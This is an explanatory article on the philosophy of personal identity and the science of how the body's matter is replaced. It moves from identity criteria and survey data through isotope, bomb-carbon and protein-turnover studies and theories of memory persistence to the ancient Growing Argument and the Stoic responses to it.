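# Personal identity and survival while the body's matter is replaced

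## What it means for a person to persist

In metaphysics, the problem of personal identity over time is to explain what makes someone who exists now one and the same being as someone, or something, that existed earlier or will exist later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* introduces it with a woman who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me." The woman and the child differ in height, opinions and most of what they can remember, and her body has been replacing its atoms ever since the photograph was taken. Her statement is still true, though it would be false of any other child in the photograph. Philosophers want to know which fact about the child and the woman makes it true.

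Historically, the question of what it takes for a person to go on existing often came up in connection with life after death, as in Plato's *Phaedo*. Someone in the next world might closely resemble a dead woman and have her memories. Whether that someone would be her depends on the answer, and so does whether she would still exist in an irreversible coma.

### One thing, or two things alike

The word "same" has two meanings here, which Derek Parfit explains with billiard balls in *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995). Two white balls may be exactly alike, or qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was, but it is still numerically identical to it, meaning that it is one and the same ball. The woman with the photograph is claiming to be numerically identical to the child, whom she hardly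 resembles. A twin in the next seat might have looked exactly like that child but would still have been a different person.

*Identity & identities* points out that judgements of numerical identity are common in everyday thought. Anyone who judges that a car in the car park is hers is making one. The notion can still sound like a logician's, remote from what people mean when they talk about an identity crisis.

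Many arguments about persons rely on the transitivity of numerical identity: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. If the child in a photograph is the student who graduated in 2001, and that student is the woman now holding the photograph, then the child is that woman. Looking alike is not transitive. Each shade on a paint chart may be indistinguishable from the next, although the shades at the two ends are plainly different.

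The other rule, known as the indiscernibility of identicals or Leibniz's Law, is that if A is B, whatever is true of A is true of B. It follows that one thing cannot both have and lack a property at the same time. Lawyers rely on this when they offer an alibi. If the thief was in Leeds at noon and the accused was in Cardiff at noon, the accused is not the thief.

Leibniz's Law may seem to make all change impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) presents the puzzle as two statements that both look true: if a thing really changes, there cannot literally be one and the same thing before and after, but if there is not one thing before and after, nothing has changed. The usual solution, also given in the Encyclopedia's *Identity*, is to date the properties. A woman who was a four-foot-tall child in 1985 is taller now, but it is still true of her that she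 was four feet tall in 1985, so nothing is true of the child and false of the woman. This removes the contradiction but leaves open which changes a person can survive.

### Questions close to the persistence question

The persistence question is what it takes for a past or future being to be someone who exists now. People often confuse it with other questions.

Finding out who someone is differs from explaining what makes them that person. A court that has a set of fingerprints exactly like the suspect's may rightly conclude that the suspect left them. But having those fingerprints isn't what makes someone the suspect, because the suspect could survive without any fingers and someone else could in principle have the same prints. The difference matters most when the evidence conflicts. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Bernard Williams, Charlie loses all his memories and acquires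 accurate apparent memories of the life of Guy Fawkes, so his memories suggest that he is Fawkes while his body suggests that he is still Charlie. Further tests would not help if we suppose that everyone already knows all about his memories and body. They would still need an account of what being Charlie consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questions of evidence nonetheless dominated English-language work on personal identity from the 1950s to the 1970s.

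Whether a person persists is a separate question from what sort of person they are. Parfit observes that the remark "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person" uses both senses of sameness without contradiction, because she is numerically the same woman but her character has changed. Someone may likewise expect marriage to make him a different person without expecting to die. A person in an identity crisis still exists but is uncertain about the traits by which they define themselves.

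This ambiguity affects experiments on ordinary judgement. *One—But Not the Same* describes work by Tobia, who found people readier to call someone the same person after moral improvement than after moral decline, and by Strohminger and Nichols, who found that moral decline affected such judgements more than the loss of memories or desires did. Critics replied that the studies had not separated numerical identity from similarity. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* shows why they should with the example of a man called Phineas. People may say that he is no longer Phineas after an accident, but nobody would find it remotely plausible for a bank clerk to refuse him money from Phineas's account on the ground that he was someone else. Unless the studies separate the two senses, their findings are weak evidence about what people think would end a person's existence.

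What makes something a person is another separate question. The usual starting point is still John Locke's seventeenth-century definition of a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Other philosophers require only the capacity to acquire these abilities, or membership of a kind whose healthy adults have them. These definitions might help to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person, but they don't help to decide which child in the photograph is the woman.

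### Embryos, coma and the wording of the question

Most philosophers ask the persistence question about a person who exists at one time and a person who exists at another: what makes them one person rather than two? In *Against Person Essentialism*, Olson and Witt (2020) object that this wording builds in an assumption.

On Locke's definition, neither an embryo nor a human being in an irreversible vegetative state is a person, because neither has mental powers. A question that covers only pairs of persons therefore leaves both out, and no answer to it could settle whether the woman was once an embryo or could exist in permanent unconsciousness. Suppose the answer is that a past or future person is you if and only if one of you can remember an experience of the other's. Taken strictly, this allows you to survive the loss of every memory, as long as you also stop being a person. Defenders of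 such a view, however, mean that you would no longer exist.

They need a further premise to get from the answer to that verdict. Olson and Witt call it person essentialism, the view that whatever is a person at one time is a person for as long as it exists. Many descriptions can stop applying to something that still exists. A lumberjack, for example, can become a dressmaker. Being a person may be different, but this needs an argument, and the premise has consequences that are hard to accept. Severe dementia takes away the intelligence and self-consciousness that are part of Locke's definition of a person. If person essentialism and Locke's definition are both right, a friend who develops severe dementia has ceased to exist, and the resident in the nursing home is a being her visitors had never met before.

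Olson and Witt propose a neutral wording instead. They ask what is necessary and sufficient for something that is a person at one time to be the same thing as something that exists at another time, whether or not the second is a person.

*The Hybrid Account of Personal Persistence*, written partly in reply, attributes the problem to the definition of "person". It defines a person as anything capable of first-person thought at some time in its existence. A foetus that will later think about itself therefore already counts as a person, as does a patient in a coma who used to think about herself. By this definition, it is trivially true that a person is always a person, and the common wording does no harm. But the paper too goes on to ask which changes such a thing can survive. That is very nearly the neutral question, which people can discuss without first agreeing on what "person" means.

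### What a criterion of identity claims

An answer to the persistence question is a criterion of identity. In ordinary English a criterion is a test, something one applies to find out. Here the word means more than that: in Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the criterion of personal identity is what that identity "involves, or consists in". Litland (2024), in *Criteria of Identity*, gives the general form. For any *x* and *y* of the same sort F,

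*x* = *y* if and only if *x* and *y* stand in relation *R*.

For sets, *R* is having the same members, but for persons *R* is disputed. The neutral wording requires only one of the two to be a person at the time in question. "If and only if" means that *R* is necessary, so nobody survives without it, and sufficient, so the person has survived wherever it holds. Having the same fingerprints is neither necessary nor sufficient. Because identity is transitive, *R* must be transitive too, which is a difficult condition to meet.

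A formula that could not possibly be false may still not be a criterion. Suppose that some *R* is correct for persons, and add to it "or there is a largest prime number". There is no largest prime, so the longer formula is also correct in every possible case, but prime numbers have nothing to do with what it is for a person to persist. Litland makes this point with a less familiar piece of mathematics and concludes that a criterion must be part of what it is to be a thing of the kind in question. A criterion in this sense can be correct but useless in practice. If persisting consisted in keeping the same soul, that would be the criterion, even if nobody could check whether a soul had been exchanged.

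Philosophers disagree about how to discover what a person could survive. The *Hybrid Account* argues that our concept of a person fixes the persistence conditions of human persons, so firm intuitions about what we could survive are good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, noting that what we can survive might depend on whether we are biological organisms, which nobody can learn by reflecting on the meaning of a word, and that gods or angels, if there were any, might have different persistence conditions from ours. The disagreement matters because so many of the arguments about personal identity rely on reactions to imaginary cases.

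### Survival and what matters in it

To survive, in the plain sense, is to continue to exist. "What matters in survival" is the relation to a future being, whatever it is, that gives a person reason to care about that being out of self-interest. The two normally go together, and it takes contrived cases to show that they are different ideas.

Suppose surgeons are about to put Anna's brain into Ben's head, and neither Anna nor Ben has a choice. The person who wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of them pays a large sum beforehand. Both are entirely selfish. Which of them has a reason to pay? The obvious answer is whichever of them will be that person, and on this view identity itself is what matters. Someone might instead hold that Anna has a reason to pay because the patient will inherit her memories and intentions, and that she would have this reason even if the patient were not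 Anna. Parfit is the best-known opponent of the view that identity is what matters; Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks have defended it.

### The candidate answers, and how philosophers divide

On the biological criterion, the woman is the child because the same living organism has continued from the classroom to the present day. Animalists add that each of us is a human organism. The brain criterion requires only that enough of the same brain continues to exist and can support a mind. Psychological continuity theorists say a person persists through a chain of overlapping mental links, such as memories, beliefs and intentions, in which later states depend on earlier ones. Others appeal to phenomenal continuity, the experience of each moment of consciousness flowing into the next. Someone who believes in immaterial souls can hold that a person lasts exactly as long as her soul does. Anticriterialists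 deny that there is any informative criterion, and treat bodily and mental continuity as fallible evidence of persistence.

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world, about 23 per cent of the 7,685 invited. On personal identity, they offered a biological view, a psychological view and a "further-fact" view, which holds that identity is something over and above physical and psychological continuity. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* list 1,615 answers to this question, excluding the 170 respondents who skipped it or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

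| Answer | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards this answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Biological view | 19.1% | 15.6% |
| Further-fact view | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Other | 31.6% | |

"Other" covers everyone who did not settle on exactly one of the three views, including those who endorsed more than one, so the first column adds up to more than 100 per cent. The psychological view leads by a wide margin but falls short of a majority. It may well have more support among specialists, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century have held some version of it. The options were coarse. There was no separate option for people who think that we go where our brains or our streams of consciousness go, and the further-fact option does not distinguish believers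 in souls from people who merely doubt that identity reduces to anything else.

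## How much of a body's matter is replaced, and how fast

Some cells and some molecules last as long as the person does, so the popular claim that the whole body is new every seven to ten years is false. Another popular claim, that 98 per cent of our atoms are replaced every year, goes back to a scientist's estimate in the 1950s and may be roughly right.

Atoms, molecules and cells need to be considered separately, because the body can replace one without replacing the others. Red blood cells live for about 120 days, but when they die the body reuses most of their iron atoms in new ones. Most of the brain's nerve cells last for life, although most of their molecules last only days or weeks.

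### Water and the 98 per cent estimate

The chemist George de Hevesy wanted to know what happened to the water he drank. *Four Tales of George de Hevesy*, a short history from ORAU, a consortium of American universities, traces his interest to a cup of tea he had with the physicist Henry Moseley in Manchester in 1913. Moseley thought de Hevesy's hope of finding out was utopian. At the time, nobody could distinguish the water in the tea from the water already in the drinker's body.

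Twenty years later, the chemist Harold Urey gave Hevesy several litres of water containing 0.6 per cent heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with about twice the usual mass, so water with more of it is slightly denser. Hevesy and a colleague, E. Hofer, drank measured amounts and examined 55 samples of urine and other excreta. In 1934 they reported that half of the body's water is replaced every nine days. They also calculated that the body holds 43 litres of water, based on how far it had diluted the dose. In the same way, if a spoonful of dye becomes a thousand times weaker when stirred into a tank of water, the tank holds about a thousand spoonfuls.

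With these two figures, anyone can calculate how much of today's water will be left in a year. Suppose that water leaves at random and that none of it ever returns. A year contains 365/9, or about 40.6, half-lives, so the fraction left is

(1/2)^40.6 ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³,

or about 6 molecules in every 10 trillion. But 43 litres of water contain about 1.4 × 10²⁷ molecules, so roughly 10¹⁵ of the original ones, a million billion, would still be in the body. On the same assumptions it would take about 90 half-lives, a little over two years, to get down to the last one.

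In reality, some of the water does return in food, drink and air. Water molecules also constantly swap hydrogen atoms, so hardly any of the original molecules would keep the same three atoms for a year. Heavy water therefore traces hydrogen rather than whole molecules.

Hevesy then traced phosphorus through the bodies of rats and concluded that the matter in living things is constantly replaced. He later learned that Thomas Aquinas had reached the same conclusion seven centuries earlier, while working out how a cannibal could rise from the dead if parts of his body had also belonged to other people. From then on, Hevesy made a point of crediting Aquinas.

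The 98 per cent figure comes from Paul Aebersold of Oak Ridge, the American nuclear research centre, who drew on experiments that used radioactive isotopes to follow other elements in and out of the body. Time reported his conclusions in *The Fleeting Flesh*. Water makes up about 70 per cent of the body, and half of it is replaced every eight days, which is close to Hevesy's result. Carbon, sodium and potassium also leave quickly. The calcium and phosphorus in bone stay longer, but bone crystals continually dissolve and form again, losing some atoms each time. Iron and some brain tissue are more permanent. Aebersold thought 2 per cent was an ample allowance for whatever stays in the body for a year. He compared the body to a famous old regiment, which keeps its organisation although all its members have been replaced many times.

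That 2 per cent was an allowance, not a measurement. Most of the remaining 98 per cent is water, and virtually all of a person's water leaves the body within a year. Whether the rest does too depends on how quickly fat, muscle and bone lose their atoms, and *Time* printed no figures for that. Its report also switches between the body's atoms and its "substance", but a share of the atoms is not the same as a share of the weight, because a carbon atom weighs twelve times as much as a hydrogen atom. The 98 per cent figure is plausible as a rough estimate for atoms, but it isn't reliable to within a few per cent.

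### Counting new cells

The best-known estimate for cells is by Ron Sender and Ron Milo. For each of the most common types of cell, they divided the number in the body by the cell's lifespan to get the number the body replaces each day, then added up the results. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021) gives the total as about 330 billion cells a day, out of some 30 trillion. The cells replaced each day weigh a little less than 100 grams in total.

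At that rate, the body makes as many new cells in 80 to 100 days as it contains. Fischetti, a former senior editor at *Scientific American*, called this "the equivalent of a new you", but it is equivalent only in number. A 100-room hotel could have permanent residents in 99 rooms and a new guest every night in the other. After 100 nights, it would have had 100 new guests, but 99 rooms would still have the same residents.

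Blood cells account for most of the body's daily cell turnover. According to *The "telomereless" erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, red blood cells make up 65 per cent of it, and neutrophils, a short-lived type of white blood cell, another 18 per cent. Sixty-five per cent of the 330 billion cells replaced each day is about 215 billion red cells. If each lives for 120 days, the body must contain about 26 trillion of them at any time, which is most of its cells.

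Blood cells are small, so they make up around 90 per cent of the daily turnover by number but only about half by mass. The cells that line the gut are much larger and last only a few days. They account for 12 per cent of the turnover by number but 40 per cent by mass. Fat cells and skin cells contribute about 4 per cent of the mass each. The body takes about a year and a half to make its own weight in new cells. This presumably means the weight of its cells alone, since less than 100 grams a day for 18 months comes to under 55 kilograms.

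The Weizmann Institute offers the figure of 18 months as a correction to the popular figure of seven years, but this does not mean that the whole body is new every 18 months, because the body replaces gut and blood cells repeatedly while other cells remain. Fischetti reports that fat and muscle make up about 72 per cent of the mass of our cells, and that fat cells last 12 years on average and muscle cells 50. Sender and Milo assumed that brain cells and heart muscle cells are not renewed at all.

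### Dating cells by bomb carbon

For a long time, biologists had no good way to tell how old the cells in a human body were. They could inject animals with a chemical that marks dividing cells, but such chemicals are toxic, and a single injection easily misses cells that rarely divide. Most of what they believed about human cells came from rodents only a few months old. In *Retrospective birth dating of cells*, Spalding, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2005) found a way to date human cells that relied on nuclear weapons tests.

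Between the mid-1950s and 1963, above-ground nuclear tests roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the atmosphere. After the test ban treaty of 1963, the excess fell by about half every 11 years as the oceans and living things absorbed it. Radioactive decay contributed little, since carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years. Each year since then, the level of carbon-14 has been a little lower than the year before.

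Plants take in this carbon, and people eat the plants or animals that fed on them, so the carbon entering a human body closely matches the carbon in the air at the time. A cell copies its DNA before it divides, using the carbon available at the time. After its last division, it keeps that DNA but still replaces most of its other molecules. The carbon-14 in the DNA therefore records when the cell was born.

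To date the DNA in a piece of tissue, the researchers extract it, burn it to carbon dioxide and turn the gas into graphite. An accelerator mass spectrometer then counts the carbon-14 atoms, and the researchers find the year when the atmosphere had the same level. Spalding and colleagues checked the atmospheric record for Sweden, where their subjects had lived, against the annual rings of local pine trees. They also tested the method on cells of known age. White blood cells, which are always young, had the carbon-14 level of the year the team sampled them. Brain tissue from infants who had died many years earlier gave dates shortly after their births.

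The method can't date individual cells. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, and the DNA in a human cell contains about 64 billion carbon atoms, so fewer than one cell in 15 has any carbon-14 in its DNA. Each measurement needed about 15 million cells and gave their average age to within about two years.

Cells in the same organ can differ widely in age. In three people with an average age of about 35, the cells of the small intestine were 10.7 years old on average. That figure combines the cells lining the intestine, which live for about five days, with other cells that Spalding and colleagues estimated to be almost 16 years old on average, so it doesn't show that the body renews itself every ten years. Cells from the muscles between the ribs of two people in their late thirties averaged 15 years.

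### The age of the brain's cells

The team used brain tissue from autopsies in Stockholm in 2003 and 2004 of five people born before the tests and five born after. In the people born after the tests, cells from the grey matter of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, dated on average from about three years after birth. About 92 per cent of the cells in this tissue are neurons, the nerve cells that carry signals. Cells from the occipital cortex, which handles vision, seemed much younger.

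That could have meant that the cortex was making new neurons, or only that its other cells were dividing. To find out, the researchers attached a fluorescent label to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons and used a machine to sort the labelled nuclei from the rest. The neurons were as old as the person, within the two-year margin of error, and the other cells were younger.

The method was more sensitive for people born before the nuclear tests. Their original cells contain only the low, natural level of carbon-14, so even a few cells born later would raise the total noticeably. The researchers calculated that they could detect new neurons making up as little as 1 per cent of the population, but they found no sign of any.

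*The age of human cerebral cortex neurons* (Bhardwaj, Curtis and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to all the lobes of the cortex, using tissue from seven people born between 1933 and 1973. On average, the neurons dated from 0.3 years before birth and the other cells from 5.5 years after it, though each average rests on only five measurements. In the people born before the nuclear tests, the oldest of whom had lived to 72, any neurons added in adulthood made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

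The cortex could still make neurons that soon die, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also examined the brains of cancer patients who had been injected with BrdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. The patients had died between 4.2 months and 4.3 years after the injection. In 515 cases a marked nucleus lay close to a neuron, but three-dimensional images showed each time that it belonged to a different cell. If the adult cortex makes any short-lived neurons, they last less than 4.2 months.

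These results are strong but limited. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so 1 per cent would still be 160 million cells. The finding also applies only to neurons. In *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain*, Réu, Khosravi and colleagues (2017) used bomb carbon to date microglia, the brain's resident immune cells. The brain replaces about 28 per cent of them a year, and their average age is 4.2 years. Because replacement is more or less random, a few last for more than 20 years.

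The hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, is probably an exception to the rule about neurons. In the same cancer patients, Bhardwaj and colleagues found neurons there that had taken up BrdU and so must have formed in adulthood. Whether this normally happens in people has been controversial, partly because researchers had trouble finding the dividing cells from which new neurons would come. In 2025 Dumitru and colleagues reported finding such cells in adults by looking for patterns of gene activity first identified in the brains of young children. The number of these cells varied widely between people. The discovery makes it more credible that adults form new neurons, but because the dividing cells are not yet neurons, it doesn't show how many old neurons are replaced.

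### New molecules in old cells

A neuron can last for 70 years while its material is replaced. In *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues*, Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues (2018) measured how quickly mice replace the proteins in their brains. They switched the animals to food in which lysine, one of the amino acids that make up proteins, contained a heavy form of carbon. Only proteins built after the switch could contain heavy lysine, so the proportion of it in each protein after 5, 14 and 21 days showed how fast new copies were replacing old ones.

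Cells also reuse lysine from proteins they have broken down, so a new protein can contain old lysine and look older than it is. The researchers' results fit a model in which about half of the lysine in new brain proteins came from food and half from old proteins. To check this, they caused the mice to start making a foreign protein during the experiment, so every copy had to be new, and measured how much heavy lysine it contained. The amount matched the model.

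After correcting for reuse, the researchers estimated the half-lives of about 3,500 proteins, which the study calls "lifetimes". A half-life is the time in which half of a protein's copies disappear. Most proteins in the cortex had half-lives of between 3 and 13 days. A protein with a half-life of 10 days loses more than 99.9 per cent of its original copies in 100 days, though the atoms of those copies may stay in the brain for longer as parts of other proteins.

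Nobody has surveyed living human brains as broadly, and they may differ from those of mice. Kluever, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Protein lifetimes in aged brains reveal a proteostatic adaptation linking physiological aging*, found that brain proteins last about 20 per cent longer in old mice than in young adults. They also compared mice with humans for one protein, tau, which helps support the internal skeleton of neurons. Its half-life was about 19 days in old mice, and earlier work had put it at about 23 days in humans. One protein proves little about the others, but the similarity suggests that human brain proteins also turn over in weeks rather than decades.

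A small minority of molecules last far longer. In the mouse cortex, about 2 per cent of the proteins had half-lives of more than 33 days, and some had half-lives of several hundred days. The long-lived proteins included histones, which DNA winds around; parts of the pores in the cell nucleus; and components of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres.

The DNA of neurons is the best-established example of a molecule that stays. Cells replace some of DNA's building blocks when they repair damage, but in cells that no longer divide, repair is mostly confined to the genes in use. Spalding and colleagues estimated that it replaces too little to affect their carbon dates. The dates are also evidence that the DNA stays, since DNA that had steadily taken in new carbon would have looked younger than the person. This evidence covers only carbon, and some of DNA's hydrogen atoms readily swap with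 those in the surrounding water, so even a molecule that lasts a lifetime does not keep every atom.

RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA, is usually short-lived. But Zocher and colleagues reported in 2024 that some RNA in the nuclei of mouse brain cells lasts at least two years, which is most of a mouse's life. This RNA helps keep parts of the DNA tightly packed. Whether human neurons retain RNA for decades is still unknown.

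Outside the brain, the lens of the eye holds some of the oldest protein in the body. In *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines…*, Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008) dated the crystallins, the proteins that make the lens transparent, from 13 people. The crystallins at the core of the lens had formed almost entirely around the time of birth, and their carbon-14 could usually be used to estimate the year of birth to within about 18 months. The only other human tissue known to be so permanent was tooth enamel, which does not change once formed, although Aebersold had thought that nothing in the teeth was permanent.

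Even the lens of the eye takes in some new matter. In *Carbon turnover in the water-soluble protein of the adult human lens* (2013), Stewart, Lango and colleagues separated the proteins from the cores of 16 lenses into water-soluble and insoluble groups. The insoluble proteins were about as old as the cells. The soluble proteins contained younger carbon in every lens, so some of the protein, or some of its carbon, had arrived later.

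### How memories outlast their molecules

A woman of 70 may remember a conversation from when she was five. If a memory is a physical trace in the brain, and the brain keeps replacing the molecules that make up the trace, it isn't obvious how the memory lasts. Crick (1984), in *Memory and molecular turnover*, raised this problem and suggested that the molecules might work in groups, with each member carrying a chemical mark. When one member broke down, an unmarked molecule would take its place, and an enzyme would mark the replacement because its neighbours had the mark. The group would then keep its mark for longer than any of its members lasted.

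Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and their colleagues believe they have found a mechanism of this general kind. It operates at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Many neuroscientists think synapses store memories by becoming stronger or weaker. The mechanism involves an enzyme, PKMzeta, which keeps synapses strong, and a protein, KIBRA, which holds the enzyme in place. Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) describes the team's 2024 experiments. When the researchers strengthened synapses in slices of brain tissue, the two proteins joined there, and the pairings persisted. The researchers also trained mice and, four weeks later, gave them a drug that separates the two proteins. The mice lost the memory of the training, and it did not return after the drug wore off, although they could still learn new things. In Medical Xpress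 (2024), Sacktor compares the process to the ship of Theseus, which stayed afloat for generations as new planks replaced old ones.

A pair would not be enough, because pairs eventually separate and single molecules quickly break down. Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, propose that the pairs join into groups of six or more molecules. If one molecule is lost, the others keep its place open for a replacement. They modeled a group of six with AlphaFold 3, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and in the model one of their drugs acts at the point where the pairs connect. They then trained mice to avoid part of a rotating arena where they would get a shock. Four weeks later they injected the drug into the hippocampus, and two days after that the mice no longer avoided the place. The individual proteins are thought to last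 only a few days, so the memory had already outlived them when the drug was injected. The experiment had only five mice in each group, and nobody has yet observed the predicted six-molecule structure in a synapse.

The theory had already survived one serious objection. In 2013 two teams reported that mice engineered to have no PKMzeta could still form memories. Sacktor's group replied that a related enzyme was standing in for it. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial…*, tested this by removing both enzymes from the hippocampus. The mice could still learn to avoid a shock during a training session, but they did not remember it from one day to the next. A more basic doubt comes from the neurobiologist David Glanzman, who once thought he had erased memories in sea slugs by blocking a similar molecule, but later restored them. He now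 suspects that memory is stored in molecules inside the neuron and that changes at the synapse follow from it. If he is right, the KIBRA work explains how strong synapses last but not how memories do.

Another possible answer is that something outside the synapse lasts long enough to preserve its shape. Many neurons are surrounded by a mesh of proteins and sugars, called a perineuronal net, with holes where the synapses are. In *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?*, Lev-Ram, Lemieux and colleagues (2024) suggest that the pattern of holes stores very long-term memories, much as holes in a punched card store data. They raised mice whose proteins contained a heavy form of nitrogen, then switched the mice to ordinary food. Six months later, several proteins of the nets still had 5 to 28 per cent of the heavy nitrogen, while the synaptic proteins had kept too little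 to count as long-lived.

The team also gave mice a drug that blocks the enzymes that cut holes in the nets. The next day, these mice remembered a frightening event as well as other mice did, but four weeks later they remembered it much less well. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the holes store the memory, because the drug blocks several enzymes, which may do other things that memory needs. Only 2 to 7 per cent of the heavy nitrogen in the nets was left after 18 months, so over a human lifetime a net would probably need renewal too. Most of the main neurons in the hippocampus have no net. The nets may help some memories last, perhaps alongside the renewal of molecules at the synapse, but they don't remove the need for renewal.

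### How much stays for life

Most of the matter in a person's body is replaced over time, and water is replaced especially fast, but some matter stays for life. In a woman of 70, most of the neurons in the cortex formed before she was born, and their DNA still contains carbon from that time.

The DNA of each cell has 64 billion carbon atoms, so the carbon that stays in the DNA of the cortex's 16 billion neurons comes to about 10²¹ atoms, which weigh about 20 milligrams. Unreplaced matter in other neurons, the core of the lens and the enamel of the teeth adds to this, but the total is still only a small part of an adult's weight. An argument about identity can therefore assume that most of a person's matter is replaced, but not that all of it is.

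## The argument from changing matter

The most modest conclusion to draw from the replacement of the body's matter is that a person is not the same thing as the atoms that make her up at any one time. Put in the first person, the argument is:

1. If I am the collection of atoms that composes me now, I exist only as long as that collection does.
2. When my body exchanges one of those atoms for another, that collection ceases to exist.
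3. I still exist after the exchange.
4. So I am not the collection of atoms that composes me now.

The first premise applies Leibniz's Law, since how long a thing lasts is one of its properties. Someone may object to the second premise because the collection seems to survive the exchange: all its atoms still exist, though one is now in the bathwater. But then part of the collection is in the bathwater and no part of me is, so the collection and I are still not the same thing.

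One exchanged atom is enough for the argument, so it doesn't matter whether a body replaces 98 per cent of its atoms in a year or only half. Nor does it matter that the DNA of some neurons keeps its carbon for life. These measurements would matter only if a person were one lasting part of the body, such as a few milligrams of that carbon. Turnover in the rest of the body would not refute this view, but it has little to recommend it. Carbon atoms survive cremation, so the view implies that a person might survive it too.

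It doesn't follow that I am made of anything besides atoms. A football club is not identical to the eleven players now on the pitch, because it will still exist when they have all retired, but nobody infers that the club has an immaterial part. The argument also doesn't explain what my persistence consists in. Its third premise assumes that I persist, and an ancient argument uses the same facts about changing matter to conclude that nobody does.

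### The Growing Argument

The argument began as a joke in a play by Epicharmus, a comic playwright who worked in Syracuse in the early fifth century BC. Sedley (1982), in *The Stoic Criterion of Identity*, reconstructs the scene. A man who can't pay his share of a banquet asks his creditor whether a number of pebbles is still the same number if you add or remove one. The creditor says it isn't, and agrees that a length of one cubit is no longer that length if you add to it or cut some off. The debtor replies that people are always growing or shrinking too, so he is not the man who took on the debt yesterday. The creditor hits him and, when the debtor protests, answers that he himself is no longer the man who struck the blow.

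In the third century BC, sceptics took over Plato's old school, the Academy, and used the riddle, which they called the Growing Argument, against their rivals the Stoics. In the version that Plutarch reports, every body constantly releases some matter and takes in more, and each arrival or departure leaves a different quantity. What people call growth is really the destruction of one thing and the creation of another. Sedley illustrates this with a man made of *n* particles who takes in 20,000 particles in a day and expels 19,900. The number *n* + 100 is a different number from *n*, so if men are like numbers, the man at the end of the day is a different man from the one at the start. The argument threatened the Stoics because they put the growth of living things at the centre of their account of nature, and nothing grows unless the same thing is first small and then large.

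The sceptics argued only from growth and shrinkage, although a body that replaced its matter without changing size would have worked equally well. Sedley suggests that they could not have known whether this ever happened. For all anyone could tell, an adult burned food and expelled it without the food ever becoming part of the body, as a car does with fuel. Hevesy's isotope experiments later showed that matter from food does become part of an adult's body.

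The weak point in the sceptics' argument is the comparison with numbers. A number is nothing more than a quantity, so a different quantity is a different number. The argument works only if a man is likewise nothing more than a quantity of matter.

### Chrysippus and Locke

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school at the end of the third century BC, granted that the lump of matter in a man's body does not last, but denied that the man was the lump. On his theory, we can describe each person both as a "substrate", the matter, and as a "peculiarly qualified individual", who has a unique quality that lasts from birth to death, and only the individual grows.

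A sceptic could object that Chrysippus had assumed that the man outlasts his matter. The Stoic Mnesarchus, writing about 100 BC, avoided this assumption by arguing instead that the matter outlasts the man. All the matter in Socrates existed before he was born and after he died, so he would be distinct from it even if he had lived for only an instant.

The Stoics never found a convincing example of a quality that a person keeps for life and shares with no one else. Hair, shape and character change, and everyone shares the quality of being human. Being Xanthippe's husband can't be the quality for Socrates, because he existed before he married her. Sedley thinks the Stoics would have welcomed the discovery of fingerprints, or the idea that each person has a unique genetic program. But identical twins start life with the same genes, and fingerprints are only evidence of who someone is.

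John Locke drew a similar distinction in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* without relying on a unique quality. A mass of atoms remains the same mass as long as it has the same atoms, however they are arranged, and becomes a different one when it gains or loses a single atom. An oak remains the same oak as it grows from a sapling and loses branches, because its changing matter belongs to one continuing life. On Locke's view, the Growing Argument is right about the mass but not the oak, because we have to say what kind of thing something is before we can say whether it is still the same.

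### Dion and Theon

Chrysippus also tried to show that the sceptics' own assumptions led to absurdity. The only account of his puzzle comes from a hostile writer, Philo of Alexandria. Dion is a man with all his limbs, and Theon lacks one foot. Someone amputates one of Dion's feet. Chrysippus says that one of the two must now have perished, because two peculiarly qualified individuals cannot occupy the same matter. He says that Theon is the one who perished. Philo finds this ridiculous, since Theon has lost nothing.

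Sedley argues that Theon is a part of Dion, namely all of him except the foot that is cut off. Scholars used to assume that Dion and Theon were two men with separate bodies who became exactly alike after the operation, but Sedley objects that two such men would not be competing for the same matter. Modern philosophers discuss the same puzzle using a cat called Tibbles and Tib, which is all of her except her tail. If Tibbles loses her tail, two cats then seem to occupy the same place. Sedley guesses that Chrysippus thought Theon was the one who ceased to exist because, if a visitor noticed the bandages and asked whose foot had been cut off, the answer could only be Dion's.

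On Sedley's reading, Chrysippus borrowed the sceptics' assumption that any difference in matter makes a different individual. The sceptics would then have to count the whole man and the man minus a foot as two individuals. But when the foot is removed, the individual who loses matter survives and the one who loses none dies, the opposite of what the Growing Argument suggests.

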